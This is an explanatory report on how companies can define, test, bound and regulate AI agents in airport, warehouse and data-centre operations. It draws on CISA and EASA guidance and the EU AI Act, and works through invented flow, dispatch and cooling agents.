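# Testing and limiting AI agents before they go live in aviation, logistics and data centres

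## AI agents in aviation, logistics and data-centre operations

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions and carry them out through other software or machines. Airports, airlines, warehouses, hauliers and data-centre firms have begun to use agents for operational tasks such as towing baggage, updating staff rosters, adjusting cooling equipment and restarting failed computing services. An agent's operating company is the business that uses it. Its supervisor is the person who watches it, approves its actions or takes over from it.

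An engineer can find out why a conventional conveyor stopped by reading the rules programmed into it. An AI agent has no complete list of rules to read, because its choices come from a model trained on data. Often the only way to learn how it will behave in a new situation is to test it.

### Kinds of agent

A learned controller reads sensors and adjusts settings on physical equipment, such as pump speed or cooling-water temperature. It usually has one narrow task and a fixed set of outputs.

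A language-model agent uses a large language model, which generates answers to written instructions, to operate software such as a rostering system or a server console. The agent reads a request, calls one of these tools, reads the result and chooses the next step, repeating this until it judges the task finished.

A mobile machine, such as a driverless baggage tractor or warehouse vehicle, senses its surroundings and moves through them, often among people. One operation may combine several kinds of agent. For example, a language-model agent could assign jobs to a fleet of vehicles that each steer themselves.

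Some systems act, while others only propose a plan and leave a person to carry it out. These advisory systems don't strictly meet the definition of an agent, though vendors sell many of them as agents. An operating company can also make an advisory system act, without changing the model, by removing the step at which a person approves the plan.

### Current uses

Most public accounts of these systems come from the companies that run or sell them. These accounts are good evidence of what a system does and who makes the final decision, but poor evidence of how often the system makes mistakes.

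Recent AI systems for airline control rooms and air traffic planning mostly advise people. Qatar Airways has a system that predicts disruptions hours ahead, so that staff can change aircraft routes or crew assignments. The airline says the system supports its staff and does not replace them, according to PYMNTS's *Airlines Turn to AI to Manage Disruptions*. Controllers also remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart under the US Federal Aviation Administration's planning system, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*. Jeppesen ForeFlight, which makes flight-planning software, calls its new products for crew scheduling and disruption control "agents", but they too make recommendations and people decide. AVweb's *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations* also reports that the company was still looking for airlines to join a development phase.

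In aviation, AI agents that take actions appear in work that supports flights. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes an airport staffing agent that checks absence requests against company policy and updates the roster in real time. This is a vendor's account, but it makes fairly clear that no person approves the agent's decision before the roster changes. Southwest Airlines keeps its agents further from live operations. It uses them to build and test the software that will replace its old crew-scheduling system, PhocusWire reports.

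Airports already use driverless vehicles on the ground. In January 2026, Changi Airport in Singapore began using two driverless tractors to carry passengers' bags between the baggage areas of Terminals 1 and 4. An operator in a control centre monitors them and can step in. The airport's statement, *Changi Airport rolls out autonomous tractors* (ACI Asia-Pacific, 2026), reports nearly a year of trials, more than 5,000 test trips and a plan for 24 vehicles by 2027. It does not report how often the remote operator had to intervene, which would be a better measure of the tractors' independence than the number of trips. Cincinnati/Northern Kentucky International Airport told Falconer (*Agentic AI*, 2026) that it is developing baggage and cargo tugs and an employee shuttle with the vehicle maker Aurrigo.

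Logistics companies use similar machines. Singapore's Ministry of Transport reports in *Automated & autonomous vehicles* that the supermarket company FairPrice Group has worked with Zelos Technology to deploy Zelos's driverless delivery vehicles. Since early 2026, Munich Airport has run a test zone for a driverless tractor that takes freight from the cargo hall towards the aircraft, starting with routes inside the cargo area. AviationPros' *Cyngn Expands Autonomous Tug Operations Across Large Industrial Sites* (2026) reports that factory and warehouse customers use Cyngn's driverless tugs to move materials between buildings on large sites, but the only source for this claim is Cyngn, which makes and sells the tugs.

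Measured results are scarcer. IATA (2025), the airlines' trade association, reported that five cargo robots succeeded in 84 per cent of 674 tests at two airports in 2024. Success rates ranged from 65 per cent for Aurrigo's Auto-DollyTug to 97 per cent for O³dyn, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IML. IATA put the robots' autonomy at between 0 and 60 per cent. One robot with zero autonomy succeeded in 89 per cent of its tests, so a high success rate here does not show that a robot can work alone.

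In data centres, AI agents' two main jobs are cooling and repair. A learned cooling controller reads temperatures and the servers' workload, then either proposes settings to the plant's operators or sends them directly to the equipment. A language-model repair agent searches alerts and logs for the cause of a fault. It then either drafts a fix for an engineer or acts on its own by restarting the server, moving the work to other machines or restoring an earlier version of the software.

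### Operational technology and the Purdue model

Operational technology (OT) means computer systems that sense or control physical equipment, such as baggage conveyors or a data centre's cooling plant. Information technology (IT) handles business records and messages. A fault in either can lose data or money, but an OT fault can also move a machine while someone is standing next to it.

The main government guidance on putting AI into such systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote it and published it on 3 December, in collaboration with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the national cyber security bodies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands,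 New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. The agencies ask owners of critical infrastructure to understand AI, weigh whether a given use justifies it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. In its announcement, the NSA (2025) said to add AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

The guidance is voluntary and does not override existing law, so following it does not give a company a regulator's approval. BP, Cisco and several cybersecurity vendors contributed to the text.

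CISA uses the Purdue model, a long-standing way of sorting an industrial site's devices and networks into levels, to show where AI is used. Devices at level 0 interact directly with the physical process, and systems at levels 4 and 5 run the business. The table's level descriptions come from CISA's version, and the entries for each sector are illustrations.

| Level | What it contains | Airport baggage hall | Warehouse | Data centre |
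|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors and actuators | Belt motor | Barcode scanner | Temperature sensor |
| 1 | Local controllers | Controller for one belt | Controller for one sorter | Controller for one chiller |
| 2 | Supervision of one line or process | Operator's screen for a sorting line | Screen for one conveyor line | Screen for one cooling plant |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Baggage control for the terminal | System that releases work to every zone | Building management for the site |
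| 4 and 5 | Enterprise and business networks | Staff rosters | Orders and transport planning | Repair tickets and capacity planning |

According to CISA, predictive machine-learning models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, where they spot a failing part or forecast maintenance. Language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the company has exported from the OT network. This describes common practice and does not forbid other uses. CISA and its partners are firmer about safety, saying that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

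The levels show where a piece of software runs, but not how far its effects reach. For example, a language-model agent at level 4 might close a repair ticket for a cooling pump because the ticket looks like a duplicate. The pump would then stay broken, even though the agent sent no command to any equipment. Mobile machines are also hard to place in the model. A driverless tractor carries its sensors, motors and local controller on board, while the system that assigns its trips may be two or three levels higher.

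### How errors do harm

The most serious harm on airport aprons and in warehouses is injury. A vehicle may fail to detect a worker and hit them. An agent that only dispatches vehicles can cause the same accident by sending a properly working vehicle down an aisle that staff have closed for maintenance. Separating people from machines is harder where both work in the same area. According to ACI Asia-Pacific, Changi Airport painted zone markings on the ground and labelled its tractors to help people and vehicles share the space.

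In airline operations, a small error can become a large delay because aircraft, crews, passengers and maintenance all have to fit together. Biometric Update's *SITA buys AI platform to optimize airline operations* explains that problems can cascade when planners deal with these one after another. In an example with invented figures, an agent considers only one flight and holds it for 50 minutes so that connecting passengers can board, which seems sensible for that flight. The aircraft has three more flights that day, and each stop on the ground absorbs 10 minutes of the delay, so those flights leave 40, 30 and 20 minutes late. If the crew can legally work only 15 minutes beyond their schedule, the last flight has no crew.

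Disruptions have followed this course without any AI. Southwest's outdated crew-scheduling software was one cause of its operational collapse over the 2022 holidays, according to PhocusWire. In New Jersey, a construction crew cut a fibre line, and the loss of telecommunications led the FAA to pause flights across the Northeast, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. Both cases show how much damage one fault can do in a tightly connected network, and an agent with authority over such a network carries the same risk. They don't show that an agent would do worse than the older software or the people it replaces.

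Data centres can overheat or lose service. Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. If a controller provides too little cooling, or keeps old settings while the workload increases, temperatures rise until servers slow down or shut off. A repair agent can also interrupt a service when there is no physical fault, for example by restarting a healthy server by mistake. The work then moves to neighbouring servers, which may also overload. The customers who lose service can include an airline or a warehouse whose systems run in that building.

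Speed makes these errors worse. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators know about it. False alarms from an overcautious system can also shut down equipment needlessly and distract staff from a real fault. An outsider can try to cause any of these harms deliberately through prompt injection, which is text in an agent's input that makes it follow someone else's instructions.

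### Why ordinary software testing falls short

A conventional software test supplies a fixed input and compares the output with the expected one. If the code and the surrounding system don't change, software that passes today will probably behave the same way tomorrow. That inference is weaker for AI agents, for several reasons.

Engineers usually build randomness into language models, as CISA notes, so an agent that uses one can respond differently to the same request. Passing a test once therefore does not show that the agent will pass it again. A hypothetical agent that makes a dangerous choice in 1 run out of 200 would still complete 20 test runs without a fault about 90 per cent of the time. A learned controller may lack this randomness and return the same setting for the same readings every time, but that setting can still be wrong.

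Behaviour also depends on training data. If a cooling controller learned from records of mild summers, a tester cannot tell from its code what it will do in a heatwave. This problem is worse at industrial sites because the rare events that matter most for safety are difficult to capture in data, as CISA observes. A model that passed its tests can also lose accuracy as conditions become less like its training data. This is one form of drift, a change in data, equipment or model after release that makes earlier test results less valid.

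A conventional repair script runs commands in a fixed order, whereas a language-model agent chooses each command based on the result of the previous one. With only ten possible commands, a six-step task has a million possible sequences, and some will be harmful even though each command is safe on its own. For example, restarting a server is routine, but restarting it just after moving all the work onto it causes an outage.

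CISA and its partners tell owners to test AI as they would any new operational technology (OT) system, checking for delays and compatibility with existing equipment. For other tests, companies have no finished standard to adopt. The agencies found that international technical standards for AI mostly fit IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety certifications that OT requires.

Before any test, the operating company sets the agent's task, the conditions in which it may work and the level of proof required for release. It also controls how developers build the agent and adds technical limits that apply whatever the model outputs. Testers then run the agent in simulators and on recorded operations, try to manipulate it, decide how much evidence is enough, and move to trials on site. Once supervisors have trained for their role, the company releases the agent in stages and keeps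 monitoring and retesting it for as long as it runs.

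## Setting the agent's task, limits of use and level of proof

The operating company starts by writing down what the agent is for, so that testers have a standard to compare its behaviour with. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests asking what task the system supports, which decisions or actions it may influence, what the limits of its use are and what it should not be used for. A warehouse or data-centre firm can put the same questions to its staff and vendors.

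The answer to the last question should name the uses that staff are likely to try later. An agent that proposes flight delays may also seem able to recommend which runway to close. If its written task does not exclude that use, a busy team may start relying on it without new tests.

### Choosing between an agent and conventional automation

CISA advises companies to weigh whether a use justifies AI. The fair comparison is with the best conventional automation, which may be better than what the company has now. If engineers can write down a rule, such as how far to lower the cooling-water temperature as the day gets hotter, a conventional controller can follow it and is easier to check than an agent. Conventional scheduling software can also match vehicles to jobs when all the relevant facts are in a database. The case for an agent is stronger when situations vary too much for written rules,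 or when important facts arrive as free text, such as a maintenance crew's note.

According to EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, aviation's strict safety standards push some applicants towards AI that reasons from explicit knowledge instead of learning from data.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with a concept of operations, which describes the system from its users' point of view. This description covers the current system, the shortcomings that justify a change, the proposed AI system, the division of tasks between people and the system, and a set of scenarios.

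The ACAS X collision avoidance system, used here as a test case, advises pilots from precalculated data that takes up too much memory for much of today's certified aircraft hardware. A neural network can compress the data but loses some of it, so engineers have proposed an extra component that guarantees correct results. The network has one narrow task, which addresses a specific shortcoming of the conventional design.

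### Three invented cases

This section uses three invented agents, with invented figures. The first, the flow agent, is used by an air navigation provider, which runs air traffic control in a region. Controllers divide the airspace into sectors, each with a limit on flights per hour. When the forecast exceeds that limit, the agent proposes delaying departures or routing flights around the sector, and a flow manager accepts or rejects each proposal. The agent must never send instructions to pilots or take part in keeping aircraft apart. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists flow management among the uses of AI in air traffic management.

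The dispatch agent assigns jobs to 40 driverless vehicles in a warehouse where people also work on foot. Each vehicle steers and brakes itself and receives a new job about every four minutes. The agent must never reopen an aisle that staff have closed.

The cooling agent adjusts set points, the target temperatures for the cooling equipment, in a data centre whose servers draw up to 8 megawatts. It sends new set points every five minutes. At night, staff check it only if an alarm sounds. It must never switch off a chiller or silence an alarm.

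### Writing the operational domain

The operational domain is the stated set of conditions in which the agent is meant to work and outside which it must not act. Each condition needs a range, a way to measure it and an action for when the reading leaves the range. For example, "outdoor temperature between −5 and 35 °C" is a good limit because engineers can check it with a thermometer, whereas they could disagree about what counts as "normal weather".

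| Invented agent | Condition | Permitted range | Action at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | Age of traffic data | Up to 2 minutes | Withhold proposals and alert the flow manager |
| Flow | Airports closed in the region | None or one | Flow manager plans by the existing procedure |
| Dispatch | Age of vehicle positions | Up to 2 seconds | Assign no new jobs |
| Dispatch | People on foot in the destination aisle | None | Keep vehicles out and recall any inside |
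| Cooling | Outdoor temperature | −5 to 35 °C | Conventional controller takes over |
| Cooling | Working temperature sensors | At least 18 of 20 | Conventional controller takes over |

When no sensor can measure a condition reliably, the company can enforce it physically. For example, a camera may miss a worker crouching behind a shelf, so the company can install a gate that must be locked before vehicles may enter the aisle.

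Ranges can also miss dangerous combinations. Suppose the cooling agent learned from records that include many hot days and many days of heavy server load, but no hot day with heavy load. On such a day, every reading would still be within its range. The company could collect more data, test the combination in a simulator or narrow the domain, for instance by allowing no more than 6 megawatts of load above 30 °C.

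EASA deals with this by asking for a second, more detailed description for the AI component alone, which it calls the operational design domain. This description gives the range of each input and how often different values occur, so developers can check whether their data represents real conditions. Werner and colleagues warn that the car industry uses the same term for the conditions of the whole system, so a company buying from both industries should check which meaning a supplier intends.

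Near the edge of the domain, control must pass from the agent to its replacement early enough for the replacement to take effect. In an example with invented figures, air entering the servers must stay below 27 °C. After a cooling fault it warms by 0.5 °C a minute, and the conventional controller needs four minutes to restore cooling. The air can warm by 2 °C in that time, so the handover must start before it reaches 25 °C, and earlier still if the sensors are imprecise. The agent should then stay off until conditions have been back inside the domain for some time, perhaps 30 minutes. Otherwise control could switch back and forth whenever a reading hovers near the limit.

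Some agents need a fallback that does more than stop them. If the flow agent stops making proposals, the flow manager can return to the existing procedure. But vehicles that all halt where they are could block a fire exit, so they may need to drive to marked bays first. Cooling has to continue, so the data centre needs a backup controller, meaning the conventional automation or manual procedure that takes over from a stopped agent. For these reasons, Werner and colleagues want the concept of operations to include scenarios outside the agent's domain to show what the fallback does.

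### Analysing hazards

A hazard analysis identifies how the agent could cause harm and what would prevent it. Aviation companies already have to carry out safety assessments, and EASA's concept paper keeps the principles of those assessments and adds guidance for AI. Companies in other industries can use either or both of two common methods.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a better starting point for an agent than a failure-mode table, because an agent can cause an accident without any part failing. STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the commands that control a system. A failure-mode table lists each part of the equipment, the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure, which works well for pumps and sensors.

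For the dispatch agent, the team first names the loss it wants to prevent, which is a vehicle injuring a worker. It then draws a diagram of the commands and the information that flows back. The agent sends jobs to the vehicles, the vehicles report their positions, and the maintenance system supplies a list of closed aisles.

Next, the team examines how the agent could act unsafely with each command. It could give the command when it shouldn't, fail to give it, give it at the wrong time, or let it run too long or too briefly. "Send vehicle 12 to aisle 7" is unsafe when someone is working in aisle 7. Failing to recall vehicle 12 is unsafe if staff close the aisle while the vehicle is inside.

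The team then looks for causes. Suppose a crew closes aisle 7 at 10:00, just after the maintenance system sent its list, and the next list is due at 10:05. With 40 vehicles each receiving a job every four minutes, the agent assigns about 50 jobs in those five minutes, and any of them could send a vehicle into the aisle. A table of failed parts could easily miss this cause, because nothing has broken. If the agent uses a language model, it could also misread a note such as "aisle 7 done by noon" as meaning the work is finished.

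The team should rate severity by the worst credible consequence, assuming that the proposed control does not exist. If the team counts on the vehicle's brakes, it may rate a potentially fatal collision as minor and never test the brakes properly.

The last step is to choose controls, starting with those that make the accident physically impossible. A locked gate keeps vehicles out of the aisle whatever the agent does. A check by the vehicle is weaker if the vehicle reads the same list of closed aisles as the agent, because one late update to that list could make both fail.

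The table applies these steps to all three invented cases.

| Agent | Unsafe action | Possible cause | Consequence | Severity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | Proposes lifting a sector's limit too early | Capacity figure assumes full staffing, but a controller is absent | Too many flights overload the controllers | Possible collision | Separate program recounts flights against actual staffing |
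| Flow | Proposes no delay when one is needed | Agent overlooks a group of late flights | Too many flights overload the controllers | Possible collision | Alarm that monitors sector load directly |
| Dispatch | Sends a vehicle into a closed aisle | Closure reaches the agent late | Vehicle hits a worker | Death or serious injury | Locked gate |
| Cooling | Raises a set point while server load is growing | Sensor stuck at a low reading | Servers overheat and shut off | Loss of service, with possible harm to people who depend on it | Conventional controller caps the set point, using other sensors |

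### EASA's levels and the amount of proof

The amount of proof an agent needs depends partly on its authority, which EASA describes with four levels. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper in June and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft adds guidance on level 3, which the 2024 issue only defined. The table follows the summary of the draft in mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), whose sublevels match those in the 2024 issue.

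| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Does not interact with it directly |
| 1A | Improves what the person can perceive | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Decides and acts |
| 2A | Chooses and carries out actions that help the person reach a goal | Oversees everything and can override it at any time |
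| 2B | Works with the person towards a shared goal, and can act | Oversees everything and can override it at any time |
| 3A | Has full authority to decide and act | Monitors remotely and can step in when alerted |
| 3B | Has full authority to decide and act | Is not involved |

The flow agent is at level 1B because the flow manager makes every decision. If the provider let proposals take effect automatically after 60 seconds unless the manager objected, the same model would move to level 2.

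EASA does not regulate warehouses or data centres, but its scale is useful there too. In practice, the dispatch agent works at level 3A, even if its supervisor has an override button that suggests level 2. The agent assigns 600 jobs an hour, or one every six seconds, and nobody can oversee them all at that rate. The cooling agent also works at level 3A at night. The company should choose the level based on what supervisors can actually do during a shift, and plan its tests to match.

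Under EASA's rule of proportionality, the effort spent on proof should match both the safety risk and the reliance placed on the AI's output. An agent that could cause a fatal accident needs more proof than one that could delay a parcel, and an agent that acts alone needs more than one whose work someone checks. The hazard analysis shows the risk, and the agent's level gives a first estimate of the reliance.

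The conference paper develops this idea for AI tools that approved aviation organisations use. If a tool's output is fully and independently verified, the tool may not need qualification, the formal process of showing that people can rely on it. If a safety-related activity relies on output without that verification, the organisation should qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk. EASA presents this as an approach for discussion, so it does not exempt any company from existing rules.

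Both conditions are hard to meet. If the flow agent makes 40 proposals an hour, its manager has 90 seconds for each. That is probably too little time to recalculate the effect on every sector, so the manager's approval would not be full verification. A conventional program could do the calculation, but it would not be independent if it used the agent's own traffic forecast. Even a perfect check of each proposal would miss the second hazard in the table, where the agent proposes nothing. The provider would need to monitor sector loads separately before it could argue that the agent itself needs little proof.

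For the most critical functions, extra proof may not be enough. Aviation rules give each system an assurance level, which sets how rigorous its development must be. In the 2024 concept paper, EASA said it would initially refuse machine-learning components at the highest of these levels, because it had little operating experience with its guidance and some methods for meeting that guidance did not yet exist. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes a statement in which EASA also rules out safety-related systems that keep learning while in use. An air navigation provider whose agent falls under these limits would have to give it a less critical job.

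The 2024 issue allowed no reduction in the assurance level of AI components. According to mefby, the proposed third issue would allow a one-level reduction for an AI system shown to make operations safer overall, but never where a failure could be catastrophic.

The company should finish this step with a short list of claims to prove, such as "the dispatch agent never sends a vehicle into a closed aisle". It can then use those claims to set numerical failure targets and, for learned models, to decide what evidence it needs about the training data.

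### How the EU AI Act classes these agents

The European Union's AI Act places most of its safety duties on systems it classes as high-risk. An operational agent's class usually depends on whether it is a "safety component". The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, changed the definition of that term and postponed the duties.

A component now counts as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. A safety component can be high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Annex I lists product laws, and a safety component of a product covered by one of those laws is high-risk if an outside body must assess the product's conformity.

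The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A of its Annex I. For products covered by Section B, most of those requirements apply only through the product's own law. Aviation was already in Section B, and the Omnibus moved machinery there from Section A.

| Invented agent | Likely route | Date | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | Aviation law, through Article 108 | Article 108 applies from 27 July 2026; any Annex I classification applies from 2 August 2028 | What EASA's rules for air traffic management will require |
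| Dispatch | Machinery law, Annex I Section B | 2 August 2028 | Whether the agent is a safety component of the vehicles |
| Cooling | Critical digital infrastructure, Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Whether the agent is a safety component at all |

Article 108 of the AI Act amends the EU's main aviation regulation so that future aviation rules take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA published its first proposal for such rules in November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that this proposal sets out a general framework for levels 1 and 2, and that a second, planned for 2026, will apply the framework to individual parts of aviation. EASA's rulemaking documents list the regulations on air traffic management and its ground equipment among those affected, so the flow agent's provider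 should expect new requirements but cannot yet plan around a fixed date for them.

The dispatch agent's class depends on how the company sets it up. If a manufacturer sells the vehicles and the dispatch software as one machine, and relies on the software to keep vehicles away from people, the software looks like a safety component. If the vehicles detect people and brake by themselves, and the warehouse adds an agent only to shorten journeys, the company has a good argument that the agent isn't one. The company can test that argument in the hazard analysis by checking whether a wrong job could still injure someone.

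The cooling agent is harder to classify. Its vendor would probably say that it saves electricity. Under the new Article 6(1a), systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation are not safety components. A recital in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the compromise text from May, supports the vendor's position because it makes a system's safety function depend on the purpose its provider intended.

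However, Article 6(1b) overrides that exemption for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its intended purpose. The exemption would be hard to claim for a data centre where overheating could start a fire. The case is less clear if the only danger is indirect, for example when the servers run an ambulance service's dispatch system.

The general definition of a safety component covers danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. An AI agent that controls cooling, and whose failure could destroy servers but not hurt anyone, therefore seems to fit both the definition and the exemption from it.

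The company can strengthen its position by installing an independent conventional controller that keeps temperatures safe whatever the agent does, which makes the agent's failure much less likely to endanger anyone. Without such a controller, a data centre operator that cannot rule out injury should prepare for the high-risk duties.

Under the European Union's amended AI Act, a high-risk system that enters service before the date its duties start to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. A cooling agent that goes live in June 2027 could therefore remain exempt when the high-risk duties begin that December, but a major redesign in 2028 would make it subject to them. The company should keep a record of the design and model version it first put into service, so it can later show what has changed.

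## Controls while the agent is being built

Some evidence about an agent exists only if its developers collect it during development. For example, nobody can tell from a finished cooling model alone whether a faulty sensor corrupted its training records. EASA calls the process of gathering this evidence learning assurance. Werner and colleagues describe its aim as finding and correcting errors in the learning process, to give enough confidence that the model will perform as required.

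### Why learned models need a different kind of proof

Software on board aircraft follows DO-178, a standard that requires a fully traceable record of development, as *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) explains. Engineers link every requirement to the code that meets it and to the tests that check that code. They also trace each line of code back to a requirement.

A conventional cooling program might have to lower the water temperature by 1 °C when the outdoor temperature passes 30 °C. A reviewer can find the line that does this and test it at 29, 30 and 31 °C. A neural network could learn the same behaviour, but it would depend on thousands of numbers set during training, none of which would be the rule on its own. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* similarly notes that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every part of a design, and that such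 explanations do not extend easily to AI.

Learning assurance therefore concentrates on the data. According to mefby, the proposed third issue of EASA's concept paper uses the declared operating conditions in place of traceability. Engineers may be unable to say which rule produced an output, but they can show that the model produced it under conditions it was built to handle. This is weaker proof than traceability, because an output can still be wrong under those conditions.

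### Learning assurance step by step

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V to make a W. The first V covers the model's design and validation, and the second covers its implementation and verification on the hardware that will run it, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025).

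To illustrate each step, suppose the hypothetical cooling agent relies on a model that predicts how warm the air entering the servers will be ten minutes after the set point changes.

Developers first turn the company's claims into measurable requirements. They might require 99 per cent of predictions to be within 0.5 °C of the actual temperature, and no prediction in any test to be more than 1 °C too low. The second requirement matters because an underestimate could let the servers overheat, and a few such mistakes among thousands of good predictions would barely change the average error.

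The next step is to select and label the data. EASA's 2025 proposal would require companies to trace where data came from, control its quality, keep data sets independent and label records where necessary, according to the agency's statement to Halldale. A label is the correct answer attached to a record, in this case the temperature measured ten minutes later. If a stuck sensor supplied that temperature, the model would learn a wrong answer, and a test using the same sensor would count that answer as correct. Engineers can catch this by comparing each sensor with its neighbours. They should find the cause of an odd reading before deleting it, because it may come from a real heatwave.

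Developers then divide the records into three sets: one to train the model, one to choose between candidate models, and a held-out set for the final check. A random split would be a mistake for the cooling agent. Readings taken five minutes apart are almost identical, so the held-out set would contain near copies of the training data. Dividing the records by whole weeks avoids most of this duplication, but each set also needs to include some hot weeks.

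During training, developers record the data, code and settings so that someone else can repeat the run. They should also record how many candidate agents they trained, because the best score out of 50 is partly luck, and the agent that earned it will probably do somewhat worse on new data.

The team then verifies the trained model against its requirements. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that EASA's objectives include measurable limits on how much performance may fall on new data, and stable behaviour across the whole operational design domain, including its edges. For the cooling agent, the team can test stability by changing a single sensor reading by 0.1 °C. If the prediction jumps by 3 °C, the model is too sensitive to noise.

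*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* points out that tests alone cannot meet these objectives, because no finite set of tests covers every possible input. With 20 sensors and only ten possible values for each, the cooling model has 10²⁰ possible sets of readings. Researchers have responded with formal verification, which proves mathematically that no input within a stated range can break a stated rule. An early tool called Reluplex proved ten properties of neural networks for ACAS Xu, a member of the ACAS X family of collision avoidance systems. Formal verification covers only the rules that someone wrote down. It also becomes much harder as networks grow, so it is not practical for large language models.

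Implementation can introduce new errors. Engineers often store a model's numbers less precisely to fit it on a small controller, and this can change the model's predictions. They should run the original and converted models on the same inputs, compare the predictions, and measure how long the converted model takes to produce each one.

Finally, they run the converted model on the held-out data, using the hardware that will be installed. If it fails and they correct and retest it several times, they will have adjusted the model to suit those records, and a pass will prove little. The company can avoid this by keeping a second set of data unused or by collecting weeks of new data.

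Werner and colleagues explain that an estimate of how a model will perform on new data holds only if the new data follow the same distribution as the old. An unusual number of hot days can therefore make a model less accurate, even if every reading stays within its permitted range.

### Turning an operational domain into data requirements

Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) applied this process to PYCASX, a collision avoidance system based on ACAS X. One of its networks advises pilots to climb or descend, and another advises them to turn.

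The team started with a list of conditions for the whole system. It asked whether the network needed each condition, and whether the condition set a physical range or affected how aircraft behave. It then converted the remaining conditions into quantities that the network uses. The table shows some of the results for the climb-or-descend network.

| Condition for the whole system | Requirement for the network's data | Reason |
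|---|---|---|
| Altitude from 10,000 to 66,000 feet | Height difference from −10,000 to +10,000 feet | The advice depends on the gap between the aircraft |
| Any latitude and longitude | None | Location does not change a vertical conflict |
| Visual and instrument flight rules | Both | The rules affect how aircraft behave |
| Aircraft able to climb or descend at 2,000 feet a minute or more | The same | The aircraft must be able to follow the advice |

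The limit on height difference follows from two other limits. Each aircraft may climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet a minute, and the network's look-ahead time is up to 60 seconds. If one aircraft climbed and the other descended towards it at that rate, they would close a gap of 10,000 feet in that time. Developers therefore need enough examples across the full range of height differences. They would normally combine recorded flights with simulated ones, because some encounters are too rare or dangerous to record.

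The DLR team could state the distribution only for values that never change, because the others depend on data that developers have yet to collect. It also assumed, as earlier research had, that pilots react instantly, and it set GPS error to zero. Assuming instant reactions is not safe for a real product, because advice that allows for no delay could come too late. If a pilot takes five seconds to react, two aircraft closing at 10,000 feet a minute get about 830 feet closer in that time.

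Leaving conditions off the list can also cause problems. MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning in aviation, had listed six conditions for the same collision avoidance task, while the DLR team listed 16 for its turning network. The shorter list omits aircraft type, so developers could include helicopters in the data without noticing, and a monitor built from the list would not detect them. Werner and colleagues make a good case for the extra detail, but they did not compare networks built from the two lists. By their own assessment, their method fully met 8 of the 11 requirements they took from EASA's objectives and partly met the other three.

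Their table format also cannot express changes over time or ranges that apply only under certain conditions. A data centre that used it would need to write combined limits separately, such as the cooling agent's maximum server load of 6 megawatts when the temperature is above 30 °C.

### Which aviation documents are final

Most of the documents that describe learning assurance are still drafts or non-binding guidance.

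| Document | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Machine learning at levels 1 and 2 | Non-binding guidance since March 2024 |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI at levels 1 and 2 | Proposal of 10 November 2025 |
| Second EASA proposal | Application to each part of aviation | Planned for 2026 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3 | Draft of 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
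| ARP6983/ED-324, from SAE and EUROCAE | Development and approval of AI in aviation products | Publication planned for the end of 2026 |

In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA still described NPA 2025-07 and Issue 03 as proposals. Its list of recent work did not include the second proposal.

Whether a document applies can depend on how the agent is trained. NPA 2025-07 covers supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns without labels. Aviación al Día reports that EASA expects to add other methods later, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a score. The current proposal would therefore not cover a flow agent trained this way in simulated traffic. Issue 03 does cover reinforcement learning, along with symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit facts and rules.

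Companies can start work before the rules are final. EASA says Issue 02 can help them prepare for approval, and that the agency may refer to it in individual certification projects. The agency also recommends early, non-binding technical talks between regulators and applicants. These talks are worth having before data collection begins, because a missing season of data can take a year to replace.

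SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, have been working on their joint standard for years. They published a statement of concerns about AI in 2021 and plan to publish the standard at the end of 2026, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026). It will build on DO-178C, the current software standard, and DO-254, its hardware counterpart. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, regulators are expected to accept the new standard as a way of showing compliance. Until it is published, a vendor that claims to follow it should state which draft it used.

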